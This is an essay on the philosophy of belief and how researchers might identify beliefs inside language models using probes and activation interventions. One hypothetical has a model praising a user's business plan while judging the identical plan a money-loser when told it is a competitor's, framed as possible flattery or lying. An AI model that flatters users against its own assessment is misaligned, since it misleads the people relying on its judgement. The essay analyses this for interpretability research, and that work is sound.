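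To show that this doesn't help, Curry describes three people in a café. Mo, the barista, represents the coffee as a French roast made from Guatemalan beans, poured at 196°F into a stoneware mug by a local potter. Delia, who is thinking about work, represents a dark roast that she likes in a nice mug, steaming enough for her to warn her son. Roger, who is three, thinks that any drinking vessel is a mug and doesn't know that there are different kinds of coffee. All three believe that there is hot coffee in the mug, but the states behind this belief have different contents, arise from different inputs and lead to different conclusions. For instance, only Roger is likely to conclude that every cup and glass in the café is full of something scary and hot.

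The same is true of animals. Kim Sterelny points out that owls use acute night vision to find mice, while bats use echolocation to find their way. An owl and a bat might both believe there is a mouse in the grass, and Curry sees no principled reason to treat one animal's computations, rather than the other's, as the real version of that belief.

He also argues that a single attributed belief may correspond to several unconnected inner states. His example is his belief that he can help himself to a certain brand of coffee in a university lounge on weekday mornings. To believe this, he needs representations of the brand, permission, things being free, weekday mornings and the way to the lounge. His behaviour follows one pattern, but a cognitive scientist might have no reason to group these representations except that they all contribute to the belief the scientist set out to explain.

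Frank Jackson and Philip Pettit avoid these problems by ignoring internal mechanisms. On their view, a belief is a functional state of the whole person, defined by how the person behaves in different situations. But Mo, Delia and Roger also differ in their overall dispositions, since only Mo would be proud of having served that roast at the right temperature. Jackson and Pettit therefore have to explain why the three patterns count as the same belief, and they appeal to the everyday practice of explaining what people do. They think this practice picks out states that would exist without it, as a physicalist thinks colour words pick out properties that surfaces have anyway.

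Curry answers with a case in which the practice picks out two different beliefs in the same person. Ella feels no joy, often thinks that she is capable of killing herself, and says she wants to die. Brown and Jones both know all her dispositions to act, react, think and feel. Brown generally takes people at their word, so he thinks Ella believes that she ought to kill herself. Jones has decided, after reading about evolution, that nobody can believe such a thing and that people who say they do are confused about their own minds, so he thinks Ella believes that she ought not to. Curry stipulates that the two men predict people's behaviour equally well, including whether someone will attempt suicide.

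He concludes that Ella believes one thing for Brown and another for Jones, just as The Dress is blue and black for some viewers and white and gold for others. His counterpart to the bees is a chimpanzee called Chimpella. Researchers dispute whether chimpanzees attribute beliefs. If they do, then unlike people, they probably don't associate beliefs with agreeing to sentences. Chimpella might then have one set of attributed beliefs for a human observer and another for a fellow chimpanzee.

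Philosophers who define beliefs by their evolved functions have a better answer to both cases. They can say that the states of Mo, Delia and Roger all have the function of registering hot coffee, despite their differences, and that the history of Ella's state determines which belief it is, however Brown and Jones interpret her. Curry doesn't deny that inner states have such functions, but he thinks attributed beliefs have a different one. Inner belief states help a creature represent its surroundings and draw conclusions about them, whereas attributed beliefs let people make sense of one another. He thinks attributed beliefs evolved together with the ability to attribute them, so a solitary species could have inner belief states but not attributed ones.

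Curry's argument leaves open whether inner belief states exist, which he considers a question for cognitive science. Fodor may have been right that the head is full of sentences, but if researchers find nothing of the kind, people will still have the beliefs that their friends attribute to them. Curry concludes only that attributed beliefs should not be identified with inner belief states. He also says that the comparison with colour illustrates the argument but "does not do any argumentative work", so someone could reject relationalism about colour and still accept what he says about Ella. The comparison is imperfect because people see colours but have to work out what others believe, and because ideas about belief vary more between cultures than ideas about colour do.

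### How well the argument stands up

The physicalist reply about metamers also applies to belief. Byrne and Hilbert identify a colour with a type of reflectance that can have many different members. They would have to do this even if there were no metamers, since two purple objects rarely have exactly the same reflectance. The members of such a type may have nothing in common that would interest a physicist, and without human vision nobody would have grouped them together. But Byrne and Hilbert point out that even if humans had never evolved, rubies would have had the reflectance they have now, and so would have belonged to the same type.

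In the same way, the belief that there is hot coffee in the mug could be a type of inner state, and Mo, Delia and Roger would each have a different instance of it. Our habits of attribution would explain why this type interests us, but the three of them would have states of that type even if nobody ever attributed a belief to anyone. So the café case shows that the shared belief isn't identical with Mo's particular state or with Roger's, but Curry needs Ella's case to show that the belief depends on interpreters.

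Byrne and Hilbert (2017), in *Color Relationalism and Relativism*, discuss a similar disagreement about colour. Brit and Mitt have normal colour vision and look at the same chip in good light. The chip looks pure green to Brit, with no yellow or blue in it, and slightly yellowish green to Mitt. Byrne and Hilbert say that at most one of them is right, and that we may never know which. They don't find this troubling, because it leaves intact most of our knowledge of colour, such as that peas are green and lemons are yellow. Cohen objects that they haven't explained what makes one perceiver right and the other wrong. Byrne and Hilbert answer that if the chip is pure green and looks that way to Brit, then Brit is right, and nothing more needs explaining.

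One could more confidently say that Jones is wrong about Ella, because a dubious theory of evolution keeps him from recognising a belief she obviously has. Curry admits that Jones may understand poorly what moves people, but replies that if everyday models of belief determine what people believe, the models that count are the messy ones people actually use. This reply works against Jackson and Pettit, who accept that everyday models determine what people believe. Fodor, who would not accept this, could say that "belief" refers to whatever inner states explain what people do, just as "water" refers to whatever is in the lakes, even if everyone has false theories about it.

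Fodor could also explain what would make Brown right, which Byrne and Hilbert can't do for Brit. For Fodor, Brown is right if Ella has a representation with the content that she ought to kill herself and her reasoning treats it as true. Curry stipulates that Brown and Jones agree about how Ella functions. If they also agree that she has this representation, Jones seems only to be refusing to call it a belief.

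Another reply is that there is no fact about which interpreter is right. Dennett originally used the example to argue for this in *Real Patterns*. In his version, Brown and Jones sometimes make different predictions, and only Brown predicts that Ella will decide to kill herself. If she does, Jones can treat his failure as noise, as Brown does when he is wrong about whether she'll order steak or lobster. Dennett argues that two such schemes could be equally reliable in the long run, and that no deeper fact would then make one of them the description of what she really believes. In Curry's version, the two men make the same predictions, so later events can't favour either of them, but they also have less to disagree about.

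Curry thinks Dennett's verdict supports him. Whether Ella's belief is unsettled or differs between interpreters, the facts about her don't determine a single correct attribution. But this doesn't show that beliefs are relational. Two people can agree on how many hairs a man has and still disagree about whether he is bald, because "bald" is vague. Baldness is still a condition of his scalp. Ella might similarly be a borderline case of someone who believes she ought to kill herself, like Schwitzgebel's partial believers. To rule this out, Curry has to insist that Brown and Jones are both entirely right, which is the most disputed part of his view.

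In *Patterns, Noise, and Beliefs*, Brons (2019) argues that a belief report only describes a belief and doesn't specify its content, which is too rich for any description to capture. This makes sense of the café case, where "there is hot coffee in the mug" roughly describes what all three believe. It helps less with Ella, because Brown and Jones give opposite descriptions.

If both men are entirely right, it is also hard to see what they are arguing about. Relationalists about colour have the same problem with Brit and Mitt. In *The Red and the Real* (2009), Cohen answers that ordinary colour words refer to how things look to whichever perceivers matter in the conversation, which is something people can disagree about. Byrne and Hilbert reply that this makes Brit and Mitt both wrong. Normal perceivers disagree about the chip's exact shade, so it has no exact shade for normal perceivers in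 general. Similarly, if "Ella believes it" means that she does by the standards of normal interpreters, and normal interpreters are divided, then Brown and Jones are both wrong. Curry says that Brown and Jones are really arguing about how best to describe Ella so that they can help her. That would be a genuine disagreement, but since they make the same predictions, it isn't clear how one description could help her more than the other.

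Curry's account may also be circular. Byrne and Hilbert point out that nobody can explain what it is to be poisonous to deer by saying that it is to look poisonous to deer. Similarly, Curry's attributor has to recognise a pattern of dispositions as taking the world to be some way, which sounds like recognising it as a belief. Curry could answer that attributors use simplified models of people's minds, and that someone has a belief if they fit the model well enough, but he would then need to describe the model without appealing to belief.

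Curry's conclusion allows the two kinds of belief to be closely connected. Dretske noted that governments work hard to ensure that every piece of paper with certain physical features is a genuine $20 bill. A bill's value is a social matter, but because of this work, anyone who examines the paper carefully can tell whether it is worth $20. Philosophers call this weak supervenience, which here means that, given how the world actually works, two bills can't differ in value unless the paper differs. Dretske thought that evolution and learning had connected beliefs to brain states in a similar way. Curry says that attributed beliefs may also depend on inner belief states like this, and that only research can tell. If Ella's case is as he describes it, though, the connection can hold only for one interpreter at a time.

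### Two models with one answer, and one model with two readings

Curry's examples are all people and animals, but his argument also applies to neural networks. A network can even have an exact metamer, namely a copy with its activation space and matrices rotated together, which computes different activations but gives the same answers. Suppose that a probe for the original model multiplies the activations *x* by a list of weights *w* to get a truth score, *w · x*. In the rotated model the activations are *Rx*, where *R* is the rotation, so the old probe gives *w · Rx*, which could be anything. If the researcher rotates the probe as well, then

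*Rw · Rx* = *w · x*,

and the original score comes back. The two models agree about the capital of France and everything else, but they have no activation pattern in common that could be the belief.

A computational functionalist can accept this, because the rotated model performs the same computation in different coordinates. A better parallel to the café is a pair of models that store the same fact differently. Suppose both place the Eiffel Tower in Paris when they answer questions and plan trips, but only one can complete "Paris has a tower called". A tourist who asks them for directions would say that both believe the tower is in Paris. A researcher who examines their internals would find the fact stored in two different arrangements, which support different inferences.

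The physicalist reply works here as well. The researcher can say that the belief is a type of inner state and that both models have an instance of it. In practice, though, it is hard to say how much the arrangements can differ and still be instances of the same type. If the answer depends on what a tourist would notice, the researcher is using everyday attribution to classify inner states. If it depends on which inferences the state supports, the researcher may have to conclude that the models don't quite share a belief, even though the tourist would say they do.

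For a parallel to Ella, suppose a woman shows a model her plan for a restaurant, and the model praises it. She then pastes in the same plan and says it comes from a competitor, and the model predicts that it will lose money. She concludes that the model believed this all along and was flattering her. The model's developer says it had no settled belief about the plan, because training had taught it mainly to go along with the attitude a prompt suggests. Both know the model's full pattern of behaviour. Its verdicts depend a great deal on whose plan the user says it is, and a little on how good the plan is. The woman and the developer therefore agree about how the model will respond to any prompt, but disagree about whether it lied to her.

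On Curry's view, it is true for the user, but not for the developer, that the model believed the plan was bad, and looking inside the network can't show that either of them is the better judge. On the intrinsic account, researchers would check whether the network represented the plan as a money-loser while praising it, and whether other parts of the network used that representation. Many users would probably want to know the result. If they only wanted to predict what the model would say next, Curry could treat the result as further evidence about its dispositions. But this woman already knows its dispositions, so if the researchers' findings would still change her mind, she was asking about an inner state.

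Curry cites work that casts doubt on whether ordinary people think of beliefs as inner causes of behaviour. People might think differently about a machine, especially once they have heard that researchers can read its activations. If so, they could come to rely more on inner states when attributing beliefs to models than when attributing them to people.

Probes could have a more modest use, as good evidence for an attributed belief even if the belief is not an inner state. In Dretske's example, a banknote's paper is good evidence of its value, but only because the government pursues forgers. A researcher who uses a probe this way should be able to explain why the inner state and the behaviour occur together, and why they would continue to do so in untested situations.

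### Whether inner states depend on an interpreter too

Curry ends by asking whether inner belief states are intrinsic or depend on scientists' interpretations, as attributed beliefs depend on those of ordinary people. Some philosophers think that what counts as a part's function depends on what the investigator wants to explain, and others say something similar about every scientific category. Curry thinks his distinction would probably still hold even if inner states do depend on interpretation, though he doesn't claim to have settled the matter. Scientists would still posit inner states to explain how a system works, whereas people attribute beliefs to make sense of those around them. Scientists could also still discover that their theory of how a system works is wrong.

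Researchers who study networks make choices that affect what they find, such as which sentences, layer and kind of probe to use. For example, how well a simple probe can read the board from Othello-GPT, a network trained on a board game, depends on how they label the squares. But a finding that depends on a scheme people invented need not be about people. Byrne and Hilbert give the example of the 1931 Standard Observer, which uses data on how people match colours to assign each reflectance a set of coordinates under a given light. The reflectances of rubies would have had the same coordinates even if people had never existed. Similarly, once a researcher has chosen the labels, the network's activations determine whether the probe succeeds.

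Errors are more of a problem. Dennett describes two people who agree exactly about what a machine will do, but interpret it as running different programs. Both think the machine sometimes makes mistakes, but they disagree about which of its actions are mistakes. Dennett says the question of which program it is really running has no answer.

The same could happen with a state in a network that might track either truth or what people usually write. Suppose it is active for "Sydney is the capital of Australia". A researcher who thinks it tracks truth will say the network is wrong about Australia, and one who thinks it tracks what people write will say the network has made no mistake. They agree about every activation, and they could try to settle the dispute by testing statements that are true but rarely written. If the state is active only for common statements, the first researcher will have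 to count too many cases as errors for the interpretation to stay believable. But the state might track truth on some subjects and what people usually write on others, and then the two interpretations might fit the activations equally well.

In that case the network would have a false belief about Australia on one interpretation and no such belief on the other, and the intrinsic account would have the same problem with the network that Curry has with Ella. Millikan's appeal to history might not settle which interpretation is correct, because a state that tracked a mixture of truth and popularity may have been more useful for predicting text than one that tracked only truth.

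## Telling beliefs from perceptions, suppositions and other states with content

Even if a researcher knows what a state inside a network represents, that state might not be a belief. Tree rings carry information about a tree's age, but trees have no beliefs. People also represent things in ways other than believing them, such as seeing them, imagining them, taking them for granted while making plans, and keeping track of what others think. On the intrinsic account, inner belief states must differ from all of these in some way that a researcher could look for. On the relational account, the difference depends partly on how an interpreter would make sense of the system, and interpreters do distinguish someone who thinks it is raining from someone who is pretending that it is.

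### Seeing and believing

In the 1960s the philosopher David Armstrong argued that perceiving is just acquiring beliefs about one's surroundings through the senses. On this view, seeing that there is a cup on the table is coming to believe it by using one's eyes. This explains why people act on what they see, and why perception can be mistaken in the way belief can.

The usual objection to treating perceptions as beliefs is the Müller-Lyer illusion, in which two lines of equal length have fins at their ends. The line whose fins spread away from it looks longer than the one whose fins fold back along it. The lines still look unequal to someone who has measured them and knows they are equal. If perceiving the lines as unequal were believing that they are, measuring them should have changed how they look.

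Armstrong answered that the person acquires an inclination to believe that the lines are unequal, which would become a belief if better information didn't prevent it. But an inclination to believe something is not yet a belief, and a psychologist who has seen the figure many times may not even feel the inclination.

Kathrin Glüer still treats experience as a kind of belief, but changes what the belief is about. On her view, the person believes that the lines *look* unequal, which is true and compatible with believing that they are equal. Alex Byrne has defended a different reply, that the person may believe both that the lines are unequal and that they are equal. People do sometimes have contradictory beliefs, as David Lewis did about Nassau Street, but this case is unusual because the person notices the contradiction and can't get rid of it.

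On both replies, the state that responds to the ruler still differs from the one that doesn't, even if both are beliefs. A similar distinction applies to language models. Evidence about France shouldn't alter how a model represents the sentence "Lyon is the capital of France" while reading it, but good evidence should be able to alter any representation it has of which city is the capital. So a researcher can give a network strong evidence against what a state represents and see whether the state changes. A state that doesn't change might be a stubborn belief of the kind Byrne describes, but it is more likely to be a record of the input.

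### What infants do with colour

Block (2023) argues in *The Border Between Seeing and Thinking* that perception and belief use different kinds of representation. He holds that perception is by nature iconic (roughly, picture-like) and doesn't use concepts. A concept, in this debate, is a mental representation that can be part of a thought and that people use in reasoning and planning. Block allows that a perception and a thought can have the same or nearly the same content. If he is right, researchers can't tell from a state's content alone whether it is a perception or a belief.

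His main example is colour vision in infants. *Perceptual Categorization and Perceptual Concepts*, which argues against him, describes the experiments. In one kind, researchers show infants a colour until they get bored, then show them another. Four-month-olds look longer at the new colour if it belongs to a different category, such as green after blue, but not if it is another shade from the same category. Skelton and colleagues found that infants of four to six months were sensitive to categories roughly matching red, yellow, green, blue and purple. Franklin and colleagues showed four-month-olds a coloured patch on a coloured background. The infants' eyes moved to the patch faster when the patch and background were blue and green than when they were shades from a single category, although the colours in each pair were equally far apart in a standard colour space.

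Older infants nonetheless seem to ignore colour when they think about objects. Wilcox showed infants an object passing behind a screen too narrow to hide two things. Infants of seven and a half months looked longer, a sign of surprise, if something of a different shape came out the other side. Infants did not react to a change in colour alone until eleven and a half months. Tremoulet and colleagues showed twelve-month-olds two different objects emerging in turn from behind a screen, then raised the screen to reveal two identical ones. The infants were surprised if the original objects had differed in shape, but not if they had differed in colour.

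Block concludes that for several months infants see things as belonging to colour categories without being able to use those categories in thought. If so, a state can represent something as blue without being part of a belief that it is blue.

*Perceptual Categorization and Perceptual Concepts* disputes both halves of the argument. Babies who get bored with blue have to remember it, so the first kind of experiment may be measuring memory. The eye-movement experiment avoids this problem, but it may not involve categories. The visual system might simply expect certain typical shades, and so see other shades as closer to them than they are:

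perceived shade = actual shade + *k* × (typical shade − actual shade), with *k* between 0 and 1.

In a made-up example, typical green is at 0, typical blue is at 10, *k* is 0.2, and each shade is drawn towards the nearer of the two. Shades 6 and 8 then look like 6.8 and 8.4, so their difference shrinks from 2 to 1.6. Shades 4 and 6 look like 3.2 and 6.8, so their difference grows from 2 to 3.6. The second pair stands out more because it straddles the boundary, even though nothing in the system represents blue or green in general. There is some evidence for such a pull in adults. When Bae and colleagues asked people to match a coloured square on a colour wheel, the participants' choices leaned towards typical shades even with the square still in view.

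The other half of the reply is that infants do use colour if they have reason to care about it. Wilcox and Chapa showed infants of seven and a half months a red container that poured salt and a green one that pounded a peg. Afterwards, the infants looked longer when a red ball went behind a screen and a green one came out. Block says the training may have given them something like a colour concept they had lacked. That would be a lot to learn from a few demonstrations, and Kaldy and Blaser got a similar result without any training. They first found colour and shape differences that were equally likely to attract a nine-month-old's first glance. They then showed a second group of the same age an object, hid it behind a screen for two seconds, and revealed one that differed in colour or shape. The infants looked longer after either change, but their surprise lasted three trials for colour and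 faded after the first for shape.

Infants in the earlier experiments may therefore have noticed the change without being surprised by it, since things often appear to change colour when they move into shadow. The reply weakens Block's argument but doesn't show that he is wrong. Both the reply and Block's argument assume that infants' expectations about hidden objects involve concepts. If those expectations are nonconceptual too, looking times can't support either side.

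One lesson of the dispute for probing is that a network can be sensitive to a category without representing it. *Perceptual Categorization and Perceptual Concepts* tests for representation with a criterion from Fred Dretske. A representation makes a category explicit if one of its separable parts stands for that category and for nothing more specific. The word "green" does this in "the leopard is lying in the green grass". A photograph of the scene has no such part, because whatever shows that the grass is green also shows its exact shade.

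If a probe can sort true sentences from false ones, the network's activations differ between the two. This could be because true sentences tend to contain familiar pairings, such as "Paris" with "France", each of which shifts the activations slightly. To claim more, a researcher has to find a part of the activations that represents truth rather than something narrower, and then show that the network uses it in reasoning.

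### Colour words in a model that has never seen colour

Unlike the infants, a language model trained only on text uses colour words fluently but has never seen a colour. In 2021 Mostafa Abdou and colleagues tested whether such models represent how colours are related. They compared the distances between several models' activations for colour words with the distances between the same colours in CIELAB, a space designed to reflect how different colours look to people. The two sets of distances corresponded significantly, and more closely for warm colours than for cool ones. So the models tended to represent orange as closer to red than to blue.

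Later work supports the general finding but also limits it. In 2025 Qihui Xu and colleagues compared the ratings that people and language models gave to several thousand words. The models matched people well on features that have little to do with the senses, less well on sensory features, and worst on features related to bodily movement. Models that had also been trained on images came closer to people on visual features. *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis in Jacobian-Space* (2026) finds that the internal geometries of language models and vision models agree approximately up to a rotation. The agreement extends to models trained on video.

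These results are good evidence that a network trained only on text can learn representations arranged somewhat as colours are. They count against the view that such a network has nothing inside it corresponding to the word "orange" except the word itself. An intrinsic account that treats beliefs as map-like might even count this arrangement as raw material for beliefs about colour.

A model may represent orange as closer to red than to blue, but this arrangement isn't enough for belief, since a paint manufacturer's chart also puts orange next to red and has no beliefs. The arrangement relates colours to each other without attributing a colour to any particular thing, so it can't by itself be the belief that a particular fire engine is red. It also stays the same whether the model is describing a real fire engine, inventing one or denying that it is red. To look for the belief that orange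 is more like red than blue, a researcher could move the activations for "orange" towards those for "blue" and ask the model which paints to mix or which colours clash. If the answers changed to fit, the model would be using the arrangement as information about colour, which can't be shown by comparing distances alone.

### Information that only one process can use

In 1978 Stephen Stich introduced the term "subdoxastic" for states that contribute to people's beliefs without being beliefs themselves. In one of his examples, from an experiment, men looked at two photographs of the same woman's face, retouched so that the pupils were larger in one. The men tended to find the face with larger pupils more attractive and couldn't say why. Some state in them had registered the size of the pupils, but they had no belief about it.

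Stich thought such states differ from beliefs in two ways. People can't become aware of them just by reflecting, and the states don't combine freely with the rest of what people believe. He imagined a linguist who believes that if English has a certain grammatical rule, then Noam Chomsky is seriously mistaken. If English does have the rule, and the part of her mind that processes language represents it, she still won't conclude that Chomsky is mistaken. She probably would if she came to believe that English has the rule, even on bad evidence.

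This gives researchers something definite to ask about a network: which of its processes can use the information? Wes Gurnee and colleagues at Anthropic provide the best evidence so far in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, the full account of the word-linked activation patterns described earlier. They found the patterns with a method that they call the Jacobian lens. It estimates how a small change to an activation *h* at a given layer would change the model's final vectors, at that token and at later ones, and averages the result over a thousand prompts. The average is a matrix, *J*. Leaving out a rescaling step, the lens then gives every word in the vocabulary a score:

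word scores = *W · J · h*,

where *W* is the fixed matrix that the model applies after its last layer. A high score for "spider" means that the activation disposes the model to say "spider" at some point, in texts of all sorts. The averaging matters because on a single prompt a pattern might lead to a word only through some peculiarity of the context.

By construction, these patterns are related to what the model says, and swapping "France" for "China" showed that the model also reasons with them. They can also represent steps that the model never states. When asked for the number of legs on the animal that spins webs, Claude Sonnet 4.5 answers 8. The pattern for "spider" is active in its middle layers, although the word appears in neither the question nor the answer. When the researchers replaced this pattern with the one for "ant", the answer changed to 6.

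To test whether these patterns matter more than the rest of the model's activity, Gurnee and colleagues built representations of such unspoken steps by a separate method. They split each representation into word patterns and a remainder, which accounted for most of the variance. Across 90 questions, swapping only the word patterns changed the answer to match the new step in 61% of cases. Swapping only the remainder did so in 28%, which fell to 6% when they held the relevant word patterns fixed. The remainder therefore seems to have affected answers mostly through the word patterns.

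The model also uses some information without these patterns. To continue a passage with regular line breaks, a model has to track the length of each line. When Claude was only continuing such a passage, the lens showed no numbers, and replacing every pattern for a number in the forties with one for a number in the sixties didn't move the line break. When the researchers asked how long the line was, number patterns appeared and Claude answered 46. With the swap, it answered 65. The swap also changed its answer from F to S when they asked only for the first letter of the number, so that Claude never had to state the number itself.

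While Claude is only breaking lines, its count looks very much like a subdoxastic state, because the line-breaking process uses it without making it available to the processes behind report and inference. The comparison is imperfect because Claude can produce the number on request, whereas the linguist can't recite the rules in her head. But the men in Stich's example could also have said which pupils were larger if someone had told them to look. They would have formed a new belief from the photographs, and the state that had influenced them would have remained isolated. The experiment doesn't show whether asking Claude for the number makes its original count available or prompts it to work out a second one.

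The two accounts of belief differ here. If Claude breaks its lines in the right place and gives the right length when asked, an interpreter might well say that it knew the length all along. On an intrinsic account that includes Stich's second condition, the state that controlled the line breaks was not a belief, even if the state that produced the answer was.

*External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Dehaene, Naccache and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment that makes it less likely that the lens detects only an urge to say a word. Researchers gave Claude a passage about croissants, the Louvre and a famous iron tower, and asked it either to name the country or to name a different one. Removing the pattern for "France" from the earlier of the layers where these patterns matter hardly affected Claude's ability to name France, but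 it made Claude about five times as likely to name France when asked for a different country. Claude was evidently using the pattern to avoid saying the word. Most of this evidence comes from Anthropic's work on its own models, although Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind has independently replicated some of the findings on an open-weight model.

A network can believe more than what is active in these patterns at the moment, just as Harry believes that plaid ties are hideous even while he is thinking about lunch. When Gurnee and colleagues suppressed the ten most active patterns at each position across a wide band of layers, Claude did almost as well as before on multiple-choice questions that test knowledge, though it failed nearly all questions that needed an unspoken intermediate step. If only active patterns counted as beliefs, a model could pass an exam without believing any of its answers.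 A more reasonable requirement is that the model can use the information in reasoning and report it when a task calls for it. Harry's opinion of ties meets this requirement, unlike the linguist's grammar.

### Imagining something and taking it for granted

Beliefs aren't the only states available for reasoning, because people can also reason with things they only imagine. A child who pretends that the floor is lava can work out which cushion to jump to next. In a 2024 paper on whether norms of rationality apply to language models, Thomas Hofweber and colleagues use the contrast drawn earlier with the capital of France. A false belief is a mistake, but imagining something false isn't, so the child has made no error about the floor.

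Gurnee and colleagues found contents of this sort among the word patterns. They told Claude to concentrate on citrus fruits while copying a sentence about a painting that hung crookedly. It did so, and in the middle of the word "crookedly" the strongest pattern across a range of layers was "orange". The task involved no orange that Claude could have a belief about. When Claude had to finish a rhyming couplet, the pattern for "fight" was active at the start of the line that would end with that word. Replacing it with "light" changed the line's ending from "coming fight" to "morning light". That state was closer to an intention than to a belief. So the lens picks up thoughts with quite different attitudes, and a researcher can't tell from the word alone which attitude it is.

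A second active pattern can sometimes help show whether a model is pretending or believes what it says. When researchers had Claude play a character such as a demon or a poet, the patterns for "fictional" and "disclaimer" were often active just before it replied, but not when it was speaking as itself. A model that marks its own fiction in this way has something like the distinction between pretending and believing. The evidence would be stronger if removing these patterns led the model to treat the demon's claims as facts, for example by repeating them later in answer to a sincere question.

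Hofweber's distinction also suggests a more direct check. Evidence that a state's content is false should count against the state if it is a belief, but should make no difference if it is a supposition. For example, a user might ask for a story set in a world where Lyon is the capital of France, then paste in an encyclopaedia entry about Paris. The model's representation of the story's setting should stay the same, but if it also has a belief about the real France, any earlier mistake in that belief should be corrected. Correction is only a sign that a state is held to a standard of truth, since a model might also revise its answer because users prefer it to agree with whatever they paste in.

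People also take things for granted in order to get something done, which Michael Bratman called acceptance. In one of his examples, he thinks a chair and a tall ladder are equally likely, and very likely, to be in good condition. He sits on the chair without checking it but checks the ladder before climbing it, because a mistake about the ladder could hurt him more. He takes only the chair's condition for granted. Bratman concluded that what people accept can depend on what they are doing and on what is at stake. Their beliefs, however, should depend on the evidence and, at any one time, shouldn't vary from one task to another.

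Developers often ask language models to accept assumptions. A travel company might tell its assistant to assume that every connecting flight will leave an hour late. The assistant would then plan long layovers, and a researcher would probably find an active representation of late departures that was available for reasoning and controlled the output. This representation would pass every test so far except the one for evidence, and might pass that too if the instruction allowed for exceptions. But an accepted assumption should disappear when it no longer serves its purpose. If a passenger asks how often the flights are really late, a model that has merely accepted the assumption should give a different figure from the one it uses for planning. Researchers therefore have to compare the same content across tasks with different stakes and instructions, because a probe used on only one task may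 not be able to distinguish belief from acceptance.

### Representing what someone else believes

To understand almost any story, a reader has to keep track of beliefs they don't share. If a barista fills a jug with oat milk and a colleague secretly replaces the oat milk with almond milk, the reader has to represent the barista as believing the jug contains oat milk. The content of the reader's state then includes the barista's false belief, even though the reader doesn't hold that belief.

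In 2024 Wentao Zhu and colleagues looked for both points of view inside two small open models. They trained probes to predict, from the models' activations on short stories of this kind, whether a statement was true according to the character and whether it was true according to someone who knew everything that had happened. When the researchers shifted the activations along the directions they had found, the models' answers about the characters' beliefs changed. In 2025 Nikhil Prakash and colleagues traced part of the mechanism in a much larger model, Llama-3-70B. The model links each character to an object and its state, and uses attention to retrieve that link when a question requires it.

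Zhu and colleagues' *Language Models Represent Beliefs of Self and Others* gives fairly good evidence that models represent the beliefs of others, because the models kept the barista's view apart from the facts and used it. Its evidence that models represent their own beliefs is weaker. The second probe detects what is true in the story, and a model can represent that a fictional jug contains almond milk without believing that the jug exists. To find the model's own view, a researcher would need statements about the real world on which the model, the user and the characters all differ.

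Some representations don't distinguish between points of view. Sofroniew and others, cited by Gurnee and colleagues, found that a model uses the same internal directions for an emotion whether it belongs to the user, a character or the assistant. If the same holds for some representations of what is true, a researcher using a probe could mistake the user's conviction that the earth is flat for the model's own. Researchers can guard against this by keeping the facts fixed while changing who believes them. A representation of the model's own view should stay the same, except where the other person's opinion is evidence.

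Gurnee and colleagues come closest to isolating the assistant's own view when they compare a finished model with its earlier version, before Anthropic trained it to act as an assistant. In the test, a user wrote that he had taken some Tylenol and that all his pain was gone. Partway through the message, the finished model's patterns included "safe" when the dose was a normal 1,000 milligrams, and "unsafe", "dangerous" and "WARNING" when it was a dangerous 8,000 milligrams. The user expressed no alarm in either case, so the model wasn't simply representing his opinion. The earlier version's patterns at the same point were "pain", "now" and "feels" for both doses, although it later gave a similar reply.

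The lens yields only a list of words, so here, as with "fake" in the blackmail test, it doesn't show what a word applies to or whether the model has reached a conclusion. The Tylenol experiment partly solves this problem by changing only the dose. Since the words changed with the dose, they very probably concern it, and a switch from "safe" to "dangerous" looks more like a conclusion than a topic the model is merely considering. But reading the activations without changing them doesn't show that the warning in the model's reply depends on them. If removing the patterns for danger while leaving the dose in the message made the model stop warning the user, there would be a much better case that it had believed he was in danger.

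## Setting the conditions and finding a candidate

Anyone searching a network for beliefs needs to decide in advance what would count as one. Herrmann and Levinstein propose four conditions for calling a representation belief-like: accuracy, coherence, uniformity and use.

Herrmann and Levinstein look inside the model because the usual ways of measuring people's beliefs don't work on it. To find out whether someone thinks rain is more likely than snow, an economist can offer them a choice between a dollar if it rains and a dollar if it snows. A language model can't receive the dollar, and nobody knows whether it would care about one. But researchers can see all of a model's activations, change any of them, and restart the model with no memory of the last attempt. Herrmann and Levinstein therefore look for something like an internal tag that marks a sentence as true or false, or as more or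 less likely, and that the model then uses to produce its output.

### The four conditions

Accuracy requires the representation to mark true sentences as true, at least on subjects the model ought to know about. Beliefs are meant to help explain why a model performs well, and mostly false beliefs wouldn't explain that. The condition resembles Davidson's principle of charity, by which the interpreter of an unknown language starts by assuming that its speakers are right about obvious things, such as whether it is raining. Herrmann and Levinstein considered requiring only that beliefs be reasonable, since a developer could train a model on falsehoods, which it might then reasonably believe. They decided against this because it is hard to say which falsehoods would be reasonable for a model trained on most of the good text on the internet.

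Researchers can check a probe's accuracy only where they already know the answers. This excludes many of the subjects on which people most want to know a model's view, such as free will and the future of the economy. On uncontroversial sentences, truth correlates with other properties, such as being easy to verify online or being accepted by most Westerners, so a probe that detects one of these properties could score as well as one that detects truth.

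Coherence requires the marks to be consistent. The representation shouldn't mark a sentence and its negation as both true, rewording a sentence shouldn't change its mark, and degrees of confidence should obey the laws of probability. The representation should also cover combinations of sentences. If it marks "Paris is in France" and "Proust was a French author", it should also mark the two joined by "and". Researchers can check coherence without knowing which sentences are true. Nobody knows whether the number of stars in the Milky Way is even, but a model's confidence that it is even and its confidence that it is odd should add up to 1.

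Plenty of things are coherent without being beliefs. A full description of a possible world in which Lyon is the capital of France is fully coherent. Herrmann and Levinstein also give the example of what most Westerners believe, but this is less coherent than they suggest. If 60% of people believe one claim and 60% believe another, as few as 20% may believe both, so each claim can have majority support when their combination does not. Testing enough combinations of claims for coherence could therefore rule out majority opinion, but never the description of a possible world.

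Uniformity requires the same representation, read in the same way, to work for different subjects. A model would fail this condition if it marked truths about cities along one direction in activation space and truths about numbers along the opposite one. Uniformity matters mainly to the researcher, who needs it to apply a probe trained on settled questions to open ones. Herrmann and Levinstein accept that a model might track truth in different ways for different subjects, in which case it would have beliefs in some sense but no single belief-like representation. They report weak evidence that the direction of truth varies between kinds of statement.

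The use condition requires the model to rely on the representation as one relies on a belief. Herrmann and Levinstein imagine a model that has to recommend an umbrella, a newspaper or an apple to someone going out in the rain. If researchers pushed its activation for "umbrellas help keep people dry" towards falsehood and it then recommended the newspaper, that would be evidence that it was using the representation. But it is generally hard to predict what such a change should do, because a model that aims to inform and one that aims to deceive would both do better with true beliefs but would write different things. The effect is easier to predict for grammar. If researchers change the representation of "People" from plural to singular, the model should become more likely to continue with "is" than with "are".

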